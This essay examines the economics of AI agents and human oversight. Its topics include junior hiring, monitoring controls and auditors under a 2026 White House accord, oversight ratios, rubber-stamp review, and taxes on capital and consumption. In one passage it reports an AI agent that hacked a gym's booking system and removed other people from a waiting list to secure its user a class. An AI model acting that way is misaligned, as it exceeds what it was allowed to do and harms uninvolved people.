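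The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Both findings weaken the obvious rival explanation, higher interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022 and hit technology firms hard. Something other than AI could still have started the decline, and AI could have prolonged it, since by 2026 it could do far more of a junior's work.

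The reason firms do not hire graduates matters less for the supply of overseers than for the debate about AI and jobs. A graduate who was not hired in 2024 because of interest rates will be just as short of experience in 2034 as one who lost out to an AI agent. But the reason does affect whether hiring will recover on its own.

### Furman's first job

In October 2026, the economist Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, was asked to choose between 20 staff who had doctorates or were working towards them and the AI systems of the day. He said he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" take the AI, and many friends and former colleagues objected. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) still argues that AI could do most of the council's work, but he accepts that he may be wrong and that his example closed off the conversation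 he wanted to start. He worries about the people who learn by doing that work.

He now favors a council with a very small staff. Realtid's *Ekonomerna räknade på AI:s påverkan*, a Swedish report, gives his estimate that about ten people with AI could do much of what 35 did under him. He would keep the chair's job and cut most of the junior ones, and he admits that this would have included his own first job there, under Bill Clinton. His plan doesn't include a way for future chairs to learn the work.

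Claudia Sahm, who worked for him at the council, replied in a column that Mint published as *AI advising the White House?*. She argues that the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas. Its staff economists, unlike the chair, aren't political appointees, so they have less to lose by objecting. She adds that junior staff are often the best at noticing when something doesn't add up, because they haven't yet absorbed every tenet of economics. Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was to write a memo, as a council staffer in the 1960s, against widening the Panama Canal with an atomic bomb. In Sahm's experience, a junior's contribution is usually smaller, such as a confused look that makes everyone realize a project needs rethinking.

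Her career shows how long the benefits take to appear. At the council she worked on why nearly half of Americans said they couldn't cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something, and a few years later she was running the survey that asked the question. Her indicator for spotting recessions, the Sahm rule, also grew partly out of a project there.

Furman and Sahm both worry about the supply of future economists, and Sahm accepts that juniors who spend their days "babysitting bots" would waste public money and their own talent. They disagree about whether employers can redesign junior jobs so that AI does the data work and juniors ask the questions. Sahm's examples show that some juniors did valuable work, but Arrow was not a typical junior. Neither has evidence on what an average 23-year-old adds to a team that has the AI systems of 2026.

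### Simulated training

Catalini and colleagues propose replacing lost practice with simulation. AI could generate thousands of realistic sets of accounts, with fraudulent entries and unusual but honest ones mixed in, and give trainees the correct answer for each set straight away. A trainee might otherwise wait years to learn whether she was right about a doubtful debt.

How much simulation helps depends on its fidelity, σ. Suppose agents take over 90% of routine work, as in the example above, and trainees spend all the freed time in simulations. If an hour of simulation teaches half as much as an hour of real work, they gain expertise at 66% of the old rate, compared with 20% without simulation. If it teaches just as much, they learn as fast as before. Catalini and colleagues expect good simulators to be more efficient than traditional education, but they give no measurement of σ for any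 profession.

Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Simulators therefore train overseers on known kinds of failure, though part of an overseer's job is to notice new ones. Trainees also need an income while they train. Catalini and colleagues describe the change as one from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice", which would favour people whose families can support them.

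### The codifier's curse

Experts who do acquire the skill may lose its value by using it, because their corrections can help to train their replacements. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. In their model, the knowledge that machines can use grows with research, and also by

β × time that experts spend on oversight

where β is the share of their judgement that the system manages to record. The unusual cases that justify an expert's fee turn into ordinary training examples once she has solved them.

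Experts could protect their future earnings if they all refused to sell records of their work to AI companies, but Catalini and colleagues think that in a global market somebody always sells. Suppose 100 accountants know how to judge a certain kind of debt, and an AI company offers $20,000 for one good set of records of how they do it. Once the company has the records, each of the 100 loses $50,000 in future earnings. An accountant who is sure that the other 99 will refuse does best to refuse too, since accepting would leave her $30,000 worse off. If she expects even one of them to accept, she will lose the $50,000 anyway and may as well try to be the one who gets paid. Many accountants won't get the offer, because their employer already owns the logs of their work.

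The curse works faster when corrections reveal more of the overseer's reasoning. A log may record that an accountant changed an estimate from 4% to 9%, but not that she did so because the client's largest customer had stopped returning calls. Agents that ask for her reasons will capture more. The planted errors and written estimates that keep her alert would also add to the record, so a firm that uses them to maintain its overseers' judgement will also collect better data for replacing them.

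## Who would pay for human oversight and how many jobs it could create

An accountant who is good at checking machines' work still needs someone to pay her for it. A firm may hire her to protect itself from its AI agents' mistakes. Insurers and courts may make it expensive for the firm not to have her. Or a law or agreement may require a person to do the checking, even if the firm thinks she adds little.

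### Firms, insurers and governments

Some firms have reason to pay for human oversight to protect themselves. A bank, for example, bears much of the loss when an AI agent approves a bad loan. According to PYMNTS's *Bank AI Job Postings Jump 49% as Agents Go to Work* (2026), US federal regulators have left the oversight of generative and agentic AI to the banks, whose job postings now mention AI governance about five times as often as in 2025. But a bank also has reason to stop paying an overseer once the losses she prevents are smaller than her salary.

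Insurers create demand for human oversight without hiring anyone. Some American malpractice insurers, for example, cover radiology diagnoses only if a physician has reviewed them. Courts can create it too. If judges hold accounting firms liable for false accounts unless a competent person reviewed them, firms will pay for reviews and keep records of them. This demand can also shrink. If an insurer found in its claims data that software alone made fewer costly mistakes, it could offer a cheaper policy that didn't require a physician.

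Governments can require human oversight, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk systems from December 2027. China's regulators long required about one remote operator for every three driverless vehicles, partly because they feared job losses among taxi drivers, but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress. In the United States, Senator Markey's office has announced a bill on where remote operators of driverless cars may work, what qualifications they need and how long their signals may take to reach the car. Those standards wouldn't set the number of operators.

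### Auditors under the White House Accord

The newest American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers that each company should have: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

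The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committee meet by then.

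Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and auditors who want to keep the contract have a reason to be lenient.

The Accord will also create few jobs. If each company hired 100 people for its internal team and paid for 100 more at its auditor, the total would be 1,200. These people would check whether a company's controls work rather than read everything its models produce, so their number needn't grow as the models do more work.

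### Hiring and pay in 2026

Managers' pay often depends on how many people report to them. Pilita Clark of the Financial Times asked human resources executives and specialists what managers should earn when agents replace those people, for a November 2026 column that The Irish Times republished. Everyone she spoke to agreed that existing managers wouldn't take a pay cut if they halved their human staff and deployed several dozen agents. Their answers don't show how many jobs managing agents there will be.

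Clark also reports that postings for banking jobs involving "responsible AI" have risen by almost 660% in a year. The figure comes from the hiring data firm Draup, which analysed bank postings for CNBC in October. According to Mint's *What is agent orchestration* (2026), Draup counted mentions of the phrase, which rose by 657%. The count would therefore include postings for programmers that ask for some knowledge of responsible AI.

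Skills related to AI governance received just over 16,000 mentions, about twice as many as skills in training and running models, according to Bao Yilong's *华尔街AI招聘从“造模型”转向“部署落地”，新型工程师成最抢手人才*, a Chinese report on the same data. Even if every mention came from a different posting, those postings would make up only about 11% of the 139,819 AI-related jobs that the banks advertised.

The specialists are well paid. Bao gives a median base salary of about $190,000 for managers of generative AI in finance. McMurray reports in *The AI security specialists on $200k salaries in banks* that the most senior AI specialists at banks can earn at least $200,000 plus a bonus. A headhunter quoted there says that each bank has at least five to ten openings in AI agent security and that small consultancies pay up to four times as much. The headhunter also doubts that anyone can really control these systems,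 so the high salaries may partly reflect how few candidates can convincingly claim to do so.

There are also few listings for the new job titles. IT Brew's *AI orchestrators are the newest in-demand AI role* reports 739 American listings in February 2026 for "AI orchestrators", who coordinate agents and review their decisions, up 1,294% from about 53 a year earlier. The job site Indeed listed roughly 1,500 "AI Reviewer" and 1,460 "AI Workflow Designer" positions in early 2026, according to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026).

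These titles don't cover people who oversee agents as part of an older job, such as accountants and auditors. Mediabistro's *The AI boom's quiet hiring spree* cites the pay-data company Pave, which found that internal auditors' share of jobs had grown by 56% since October 2023, though only from 0.057% to 0.089%, or about nine jobs in 10,000. Pave connects this growth to companies' need to account for decisions that AI makes or influences.

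Broader evidence suggests that agents have so far reduced hiring. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied 34.8 million American job postings by listed companies. They measured each company's exposure by how closely its share price moved with the growth of agent use on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to more than 400 AI models. In the six months after Anthropic released a much more capable coding agent in September 2025, growth in postings was 4.7% lower at companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher.

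The decline was concentrated in jobs below senior level. If overseeing agents were already a large source of work, exposed companies should have posted more jobs that expect people to use AI tools, but Borri and colleagues found little change in those postings. They also found no fall in advertised pay. However, share prices reflect investors' beliefs about a company, and the exposed companies may have cut hiring for other reasons.

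Some of the move from doing work to judging it predates AI agents. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scored 19,265 task descriptions by how much of each task is execution. Since 2012, employment has grown more slowly in the white-collar occupations with the most execution than in others, and the gap did not widen noticeably after 2022.

### How many agents one person can follow

Brian Elliott, a former Google executive who advises companies on the future of work, told Clark that he had heard people say engineers should use ten agents at once. He has learned to run no more than two or three.

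Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 American workers. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced the mental fatigue that the researchers call "brain fry", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* reports that the researchers found productivity suffered beyond three agents at a time and recommended limits on how many one worker oversees.

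The robotaxi company Waymo uses far fewer people per machine. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). A person overseeing three agents can give each one 20 minutes an hour. If all of Waymo's vehicles were on the road, an assistant could give each one 1.4 minutes an hour.

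Staffing Waymo's 70 remote assistant posts around the clock takes about 294 people who each work 40 hours a week. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week. If a taxi driver gives 80 rides a week, the same rides would employ 5,000 drivers, or 17 for every remote assistant. About half of the assistants on duty are in the Philippines, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*, so the jobs needn't be in the same country as the rides. The assistants also do less than an overseer would, since they answer questions from the driving software, which can reject their advice.

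A few assistants can cover many cars only because the cars rarely need help at the same moment. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, requests from Waymo's cars overwhelmed the assistants and left groups of cars idling at intersections (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*). One assistant can handle 43 cars if each needs the usual minute of help an hour, but if they all need five minutes in the same hour, it takes four assistants. A company must either pay extra assistants who are idle most of the time or accept that its cars will sometimes stop.

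### Overseers for a trillion workers

Lydia Nottingham argues in a blog post that even a tiny share of all work could employ everyone if machines did enough work. She estimates that about 4 billion people already work alongside machines that do as much as another 100 billion average workers could have done in 1700. If the total grew to the equivalent of a trillion such workers, people could still have jobs in management, oversight and monitoring.

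The post puts the human share of that trillion at 0.04%, but that is only 400 million people. Keeping 4 billion people employed would take 0.4%, or one person for every 249 machine workers. In a 40-hour week, each person could spend just under ten minutes on each machine worker. With 400 million overseers, each machine worker would get less than one minute a week.

A trillion agents would produce more than enough work for people to check. The number of jobs depends on how much of it somebody pays them to check:

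jobs = agents × share of their work that people review / agents one person can follow

If one person can follow three agents, 4 billion jobs require people to review 1.2% of all the agents' work. If better tools let each person follow 30, people would have to review 12% to keep the same number of jobs. If each person still follows three but people review only 0.12% of the work, 400 million jobs remain. Many of the post's machine workers would need no review at all, just as nobody checks each furrow ploughed by a tractor, even though it does the work of many people from 1700.

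Nottingham compares future overseers to the people who sit in Tesla's robotaxis and watch the road. One commenter replied that nobody sits in Waymo's cars any more. Another doubted that oversight would create enough work for full employment, even if people keep overseeing AI in important tasks.

Gan's model assumes, but doesn't show, that the human share of evaluation work will never fall to zero, because people can't fully delegate certification, liability and ownership of a judgement. It doesn't specify how large the remaining share would be. Kevin Gosschalk, who runs the cybersecurity company Arkose Labs, told IT Brew that managing agents would probably remain a human task for the next 18 months, but that he wouldn't be shocked if an AI system could do it after that. Armando Franco of the IT services company TEKsystems expects the role to be permanent because agents, like junior employees,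 will keep needing supervision.

More output doesn't automatically lead firms to hire more checkers. In an example from Gan, machines check 20% of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If output doubles and nobody hires more people, the checked share falls to 40%. To get back to 60%, a firm would have to double its human checking, but it could instead accept the lower share.

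Growth figures for 2025 suggest that many firms are letting the share of agents' work that people check fall, or are using machines to check it. According to Borri and colleagues, listings for AI orchestrators rose 14-fold between February 2025 and February 2026, while the text that agents processed on OpenRouter rose about 500-fold. The comparison is crude, since OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use and gained customers over the period. But hiring on that scale could keep up only if agents needed much less supervision than they did a year earlier.

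### When the firm without reviewers wins

Competition may push the human share down even where review is worth its cost. Two accounting firms use the same agent, which prepares a set of accounts for $5. One set in ten contains an error that will cost somebody $500. The first firm pays an accountant $15 to check each set, and she catches 80% of the errors, so the firm spends $20 a set and leaves $10 of expected losses. The second firm checks nothing, so it spends $5 a set and leaves $50 of expected losses. Including those losses, a set costs $30 with review and $55 without it.

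But each firm sets its price by its own costs, which depend on how much of the loss it has to pay.

| Share of losses the firm pays | Cost with review | Cost without review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20.00 | $5.00 |
| 20% | $22.00 | $15.00 |
| 37.5% | $23.75 | $23.75 |
| 100% | $30.00 | $55.00 |

If firms bear less than 37.5% of the loss, the firm without reviewers can charge less than the firm with them. Clients who bear the rest of the loss would still pay for review if they knew how often each firm was wrong. If they can't tell, or if the loss falls on a bank that relies on the accounts when lending, clients will choose the lower price.

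Delay can determine which firm clients choose, even when they know everything and bear every loss. Suppose 2,000 clients want their accounts at the end of the month, and the first firm has ten accountants who can each check 24 sets a day. The last client waits more than eight days and the average client about four. If each day costs a client $10, the wait costs about $42 on average, more than the $25 that review saves. Clients therefore choose the second firm, which delivers everything the same day.

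A firm that skips human review should sometimes win the business, because errors can be too rare for review to be worth its cost. This is harmful when review is worth more than it costs but the firm that skips it still wins.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi expects this pressure at every level, from individuals to governments, with those who hand more decisions to AI beating those who insist on staying in the loop, even if the AI does exactly what its users tell it. But this outcome doesn't always follow when machines are faster. In the example above, the first firm could hire more accountants for the busiest days, or send them only the most doubtful accounts and release the rest at once.

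### Private gains and shared failures

Catalini and colleagues treat externalities, losses that fall on people other than those who made the decision, as the main market failure of an economy run by agents. In their account, a firm that deploys unverified agents keeps the gains, while everyone shares the risk of hidden failures. They call this the "Trojan Horse" externality because the agents' work looks good by the firm's own measures but violates what people actually wanted.

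The problem already exists on a small scale. Clark mentions an AI agent in Australia that hacked a gym's system to get its user a place in a Pilates class, and removed other people from the waiting list. The user would have been satisfied, and only the people who lost their places on the list had a reason to pay for a human to check the agent's actions.

Catalini and colleagues worry that such failures will accumulate unseen while economic statistics count the agents' work as output. They call the result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured production grows rapidly but people get little real benefit. If thousands of firms use the same model and it misjudges one kind of debt, lenders may also discover all the false accounts at once. A firm deciding whether to check its own accounts has no reason to consider how much it adds to that risk. The size of this externality is unknown, and firms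 that care about their reputation or want clients to return will limit some of it without any new law.

### Liability, insurance and public money

The most direct remedy is liability, which makes the firm pay more of the loss. In the example of the two firms, a court that made both pay half the loss would be enough for review to win. Liability works less well when the loss appears years later or nobody can trace it to the agent, and it fails when the firm can't pay.

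Suppose a small firm would have to spend $150,000 a year to review all its accounts. Without review, it has a 1 in 20 chance each year of a failure that costs others $5 million, which averages $250,000 a year. Review would prevent 80% of these failures and save an average of $200,000 a year, so it is worth buying. But if the firm has only $1 million in assets, it can't lose more than that. Review then saves the firm just $40,000 a year, so the firm won't buy it.

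Compulsory insurance can close that gap. An insurer covering the full $5 million would have to charge at least $250,000 a year if the firm did no review, but could charge as little as $50,000 if it did. The firm would spend $150,000 on review to save $200,000 on its premium. Catalini and colleagues expect such a business, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service", to grow around people and companies that can judge the risk of agents' work and guarantee the results.

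Insurers need to know how often failures happen, though, and a new AI agent has no record of claims. They also rely on failures being mostly independent, so that premiums from the many firms without a claim pay for the few with one. But firms that use the same model may all claim in the same year. And if automatic monitoring prevented as many failures as an accountant did, an insurer would offer the same discount for it.

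Public funding is similarly limited as a source of jobs. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat the tools and reliable data needed for verification as public goods. For example, a large collection of accounts containing known frauds would help every firm test its agents, but no single firm would gain enough to justify paying for it alone. Because everyone could use the same collection, it could prevent many errors at little cost, but it also wouldn't take many people to produce.

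### Reviewers who only sign

Mandatory review stops firms from undercutting each other by skipping review, at least within one country. thezvi objects that such rules would be expensive, hard to enforce and under extreme pressure from competing jurisdictions. Some people would also agree to act as fronts for decisions an AI had made. More basically, the reviewers might not do anything, because someone who doesn't understand a decision and knows she may lose her job if she slows things down will tend to approve it.

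If the rule requires only an accountant's signature, a firm has no reason to pay for a real check. A real check of a set of accounts takes 20 minutes, so checking 10,000 sets a day would take about 417 accountants. If they glanced at each set for one minute and signed it, 21 would be enough. Rubber-stamping would therefore remove most of the jobs the rule could create, as well as the protection it is supposed to provide.

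The few human reviewers who remain would be paid largely to take the blame for mistakes. If the law lets a firm pass its liability to them, this is worse than having no reviewers, because the firm has less reason to prevent losses and an accountant with $200,000 in savings can't cover a $5 million loss. A requirement for human review works better if the firm stays liable for what its reviewers approve.

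Regulators can also test whether reviewers actually check the work. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes that they look at how often reviewers reject or correct a system's output, their reasons, the time they spend and their training. If accountants averaged one minute per review, for example, regulators could tell that they were only signing. Reviewers must also have the authority to refuse and enough time to use it.

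Rejection rates are harder to interpret. The paper notes that a high rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight and recommends studying individual cases too. A low rate is just as ambiguous. If 1% of the accounts contain errors, a careful accountant approves about 99% of them, and one who never looks approves 100%. Planting errors in the accounts would show much faster which accountant is checking them.

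Even honest review can become mainly a way to give people an income. At a 1% error rate, the accountant's $15 check is worth only $4. If a law still requires it, clients pay the other $11 to keep an accountant employed. Voters may want that, and concern for taxi drivers' jobs was one motive for the Chinese rule on remote operators. But a government could give the accountant the same money without making her spend her working day on checks that are worth much less than they cost.

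## How income is divided when wages no longer track output

A law that makes clients pay accountants for needless checks gives accountants some of the income from machines. But even useful, well-paid oversight may do little to change how income is divided across an economy, because total wages can stay flat while output grows.

Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of output a year. They receive 60 in wages, or 0.6 each, and the owners of capital receive the other 40. Machines then raise output to 1,000 while total wages stay at 60. Labour's share falls from 60% to 6%, and in Restrepo's model it would keep falling towards zero. Someone who owns a tenth of the capital now receives 94 of the remaining 940, more than all 100 people together earn from their work.

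Oversight can change how workers divide the 60 among themselves. If ten of them become overseers and earn five times as much as the rest, each overseer gets 2.1 and each of the other workers gets 0.43. The ten overseers together still earn less than a quarter of what the owner of a tenth of the capital receives. To bring labour's share back to 60%, total pay for human work would have to rise tenfold, to 600.

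### Whether people run out of tasks

Wages are more likely to keep up with output if there are always tasks that only people can do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning how much compute a machine needs to do them. Adding figures takes very little compute, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. Machines can do more complex tasks every year. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually do them all. The brain's finite computing capacity is a reason to expect such a limit.

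New kinds of jobs may not keep wages in line with output, because they don't always involve new tasks. Writing prompts for an AI model was a new job, but it consists of old tasks such as deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging whether to try again.

People can lose their advantage before machines can do everything. In the model, an hour of work earns more than the machine that could replace it only as long as

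capital / labour > f / (1 − f)

where f is the share of tasks that machines can do, and one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour on any of those tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, people keep their advantage until machines can do 91% of tasks. Beyond that point, the remaining tasks can't occupy everyone, so some people have to work at the machines' price, and competition brings everyone's wage down to it. In one of the paper's examples, wages rise steeply until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%.

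Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No limit, and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Rise roughly with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Limited, and machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Limited, and machines can do everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
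| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

Even an endless supply of human tasks doesn't guarantee good wages, because people also need enough capital to work with. With the paper's numbers, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. At an automation rate of 12%, the formulas give wage growth of 12% and output growth of 18%, so labour's share shrinks even though wages rise. Above 18%, machines take over tasks faster than capital can grow, and wages fall to what machines earn and stay there.

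A scarce natural resource can also make wages fall in the favourable scenario, as in Barnett's argument about land. Korinek and Suh extend their business-as-usual scenario by adding a scarce resource that receives 10% of income. Wages then peak after about ten years, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines.

The model also takes the pace of automation as given. Nottingham objects in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that high wages are themselves a reason to automate, so the pace may not stay slow enough for wages to keep up.

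Society could instead reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". Enough of them would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also help workers, but it would forgo a growing share of output. Suppose slowing automation left output at 500 instead of 1,000 and raised total wages from 60 to 100. Workers would gain 40 and owners would lose 540. A 4.3% tax on the owners' 940 would raise the same 40 without slowing automation, if owners couldn't avoid the tax and it didn't slow growth.

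### Why much better machines may be better for workers

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that if machines take over a task, workers have reason to hope they do it extremely cheaply. For example, farm machines have made corn so cheap that a pound costs about 10 cents at the farm gate, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4. Much of the difference pays for transport, packaging and shops, which still need people. Similarly, computers are everywhere, but American business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4% of GDP because computing is so cheap.

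Suppose customers spend $100 on a service, of which $60 pays for work that a machine can learn and $40 for work that only people can do. They keep spending $100 in total even if the price of the service changes.

| Machine's price for its part | Price of the service | Amount customers buy | Total paid to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | $100 | 1 | $100 |
| $54 | $94 | 1.06 | $43 |
| $0.60 | $40.60 | 2.46 | $99 |

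A machine that is only slightly cheaper than people takes their work and creates almost no new work. A far cheaper machine cuts the price of the service by more than half, and customers buy so much more of it that people earn nearly as much in total as before.

This happens only if customers spend what they save on things that need people, and the workers who lost the $60 of work can do the work those things require. In 1830, riots broke out in England after threshing machines took away farm labourers' winter work, though there were few or none in areas with more alternative jobs. Competition must also bring the machine's price down to its cost. Above all, people must keep doing the $40 of work. In Restrepo's model they don't, because machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work.

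Cheaper goods don't compensate everybody for lower pay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) measures wages by what they can buy. By that measure, wages fall for workers whom AI can replace, such as routine coders. They grow as fast as the economy for doctors, teachers and others who use AI but don't compete with it, and faster for the engineers who build AI.

Because total output grows, a tax on those engineers can leave all three groups better off than before AI. If the tax only has to preserve the replaced workers' old standard of living, its rate rises at first, then falls once the engineers are so rich that a small share of their pay is enough. For everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising.

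A company with a monopoly on AI would charge more and sell less, so fewer people would lose their work, but there would also be less income to share. A tax on its profits could eventually compensate the losers, but not at first. The model assumes that workers make AI without capital, so under competition all income still goes to labour. It therefore leaves out the 940 in the opening example.

### Inequality among the owners of capital

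A low labour share would matter less if everyone owned a similar amount of capital, but ownership is far more unequal than pay. In 2023, the wealthiest 1% of American households held 54% of the listed shares that households owned, and the bottom half held 1%. Suppose the 100 people in the opening example own capital in those proportions and all earn the same wage.

| | Income when output is 100 | Income when output is 1,000 |
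|---|---|---|
| Richest person | 22 | 508 |
| Next 9 people | 21 | 372 |
| Next 40 people | 26 | 80 |
| Poorest 50 people | 30 | 39 |

The poorest 50 people are about 30% better off than before, but the richest person's income has risen from 37 to 645 times their average. Other kinds of wealth, such as houses, are more evenly spread than shares, so the example exaggerates today's inequality. But a cheap house is of little use in making chips or robots, so its owner may gain little from automation.

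The ownership figures come from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They revisit Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality grows without limit unless governments redistribute, because the rich save more and get higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. As the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. That correction disappears once machines can do the workers' jobs too.

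Differences in saving then grow into much larger differences in wealth. Suppose two people start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year on it. One reinvests four-fifths of the return and the other two-fifths, so their fortunes grow by 16% and 8% a year. After 50 years, the first is about 36 times as rich as the second. Someone who spends their capital can't rebuild it by working, because wages are too small.

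Unequal access to investments would widen the gap further. Private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel expect that share to keep growing, but say AI could also make it easier to pool small savings. They conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They especially favor taxing large inheritances, because people care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, so an inheritance tax would reduce saving less than a tax on wealth they plan to spend themselves.

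In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replies that a labour share of zero is an extreme case. It requires either that machines replace people perfectly in every task or that capital keeps growing forever. Capital keeps growing only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year because better hardware replaces it, and savers want a 3% return, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many there already are. If new machines earn less, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

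Korinek and Suh's simulations assume that once machines can do everything, capital earns 50% a year and loses 10% of its value each year. If it lost 30%, their formula would give long-run growth of 8% instead of 18%. How income is divided also depends on where labour's share settles. If workers kept 20% of the 1,000 in the example, the poorest 50 people would receive 108 instead of 39, though the richest person would still get 434.

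Albrecht's other objection is that the tax discourages investment and so lowers wages. If savers insist on a return of 5% after tax, a 50% tax on returns means that an investment has to earn 10% before tax. Nobody then builds the machines that would have earned 7%, and the people who would have worked with them are less productive and earn less. People could still respond to the tax by saving less, even if an international agreement stopped capital from moving to countries with lower taxes.

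If savers never accept a return below 5%, wages eventually fall by more than the tax raises, so even giving workers all the revenue wouldn't make up for the loss. In the meantime, the tax also falls on existing machines, whose owners can't undo the investment, so the loss to workers may be many years away. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, but they would impose it anyway to limit inequality. The economist Basil Halperin, whom Albrecht cites, points out that governments could tax consumption or land instead.

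### What governments could tax or hand out

Any of these policies could outlast wages as a source of income, but they reach different people and fail in different ways.

| Policy | What it taxes or transfers | Whom it reaches | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | Wealth or the income from it | Owners of capital | They save less or invest abroad |
| Compute tax | Chips and data centres | AI companies and, through prices, their customers | It slows investment and misses other capital |
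| Consumption tax | Spending | Everyone who buys things | Owners who reinvest pay little for years |
| Public wealth fund | Returns on shares the state owns | Whoever the state pays | It may own the wrong companies |
| Universal shares | Part-ownership of companies | Each person who gets shares | People may sell them |
| Compute allowance | A right to use or rent out compute | Each person with an allowance | Its value changes with the price of compute |
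| Basic income | Cash | Everyone, with or without a job | A later government can cut it |
| Wage subsidy | Extra pay for each hour of work | Only people with jobs | It costs more as market wages fall |

### Finding a new tax base

Governments now depend mainly on work for their revenue. Korinek told Sablik (2025), in the interview *Anton Korinek*, that taxes on labour probably provide more than two-thirds of it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output:

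s / (1 + ε × s)

where s is labour's share of income, and ε is how strongly people cut back their work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the most that the tax can raise is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, but less than 6% when labour's share is 6%. All American taxes together currently raise about 25%.

Korinek and Lockwood would therefore move first to taxing consumption. Unlike a tax on the returns to capital, a constant consumption tax doesn't make saving less attractive. With a 25% tax, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax. If the owner saves the $100 for a year at 5%, she can buy goods worth $84, which is 5% more. A 50% tax on returns would cut that gain to 2.5%. The consumption tax would have to be about 37.5% to raise as much as all American taxes do now.

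Higher consumption tax rates would give people more reason to evade the tax or do things for themselves instead of paying for them. Korinek and Lockwood find that if those problems limit how much consumption taxes can raise, some tax on capital income is worthwhile even though it reduces growth. They would also tax rents, which are returns above what investors need to invest, such as income from land or a monopoly. Such taxes needn't discourage investment, but in practice it is hard to tell rents from a reward for taking risks. Trammell and Patel doubt that natural resources could provide enough revenue, since these resources account for only about 5% of the world's income.

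The economists disagree partly because they want to equalise different things. Suppose the owner who receives 94 spends only 4 and reinvests the rest. A 37.5% consumption tax takes 1.5 from her this year. By Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning, she has only postponed the tax on the other 90, because she or her heirs will pay it when they spend the money. In an addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel accept that this tax is efficient when the size of a fortune doesn't affect its returns. But the tax doesn't stop the gap between fortunes from widening, and the power that comes with wealth is one reason Trammell and Patel want to tax capital directly.

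Korinek and Lockwood also describe a later stage, in which AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax would miss that share. For this stage, they recommend taxing AI capital at the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at around 4%. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to tax later.

That timing explains why Korinek and Lockwood treat two similar-sounding taxes differently. A tax on the tokens people buy for their own use is a consumption tax, and governments could collect it through existing sales taxes. A tax on chips or data centres raises the cost of building AI, so they would save it for the later stage. *Position* (2026) argues for token taxes and proposes audits to enforce them. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects to using a compute tax to pay for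 a basic income, arguing that the case for it relies on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change.

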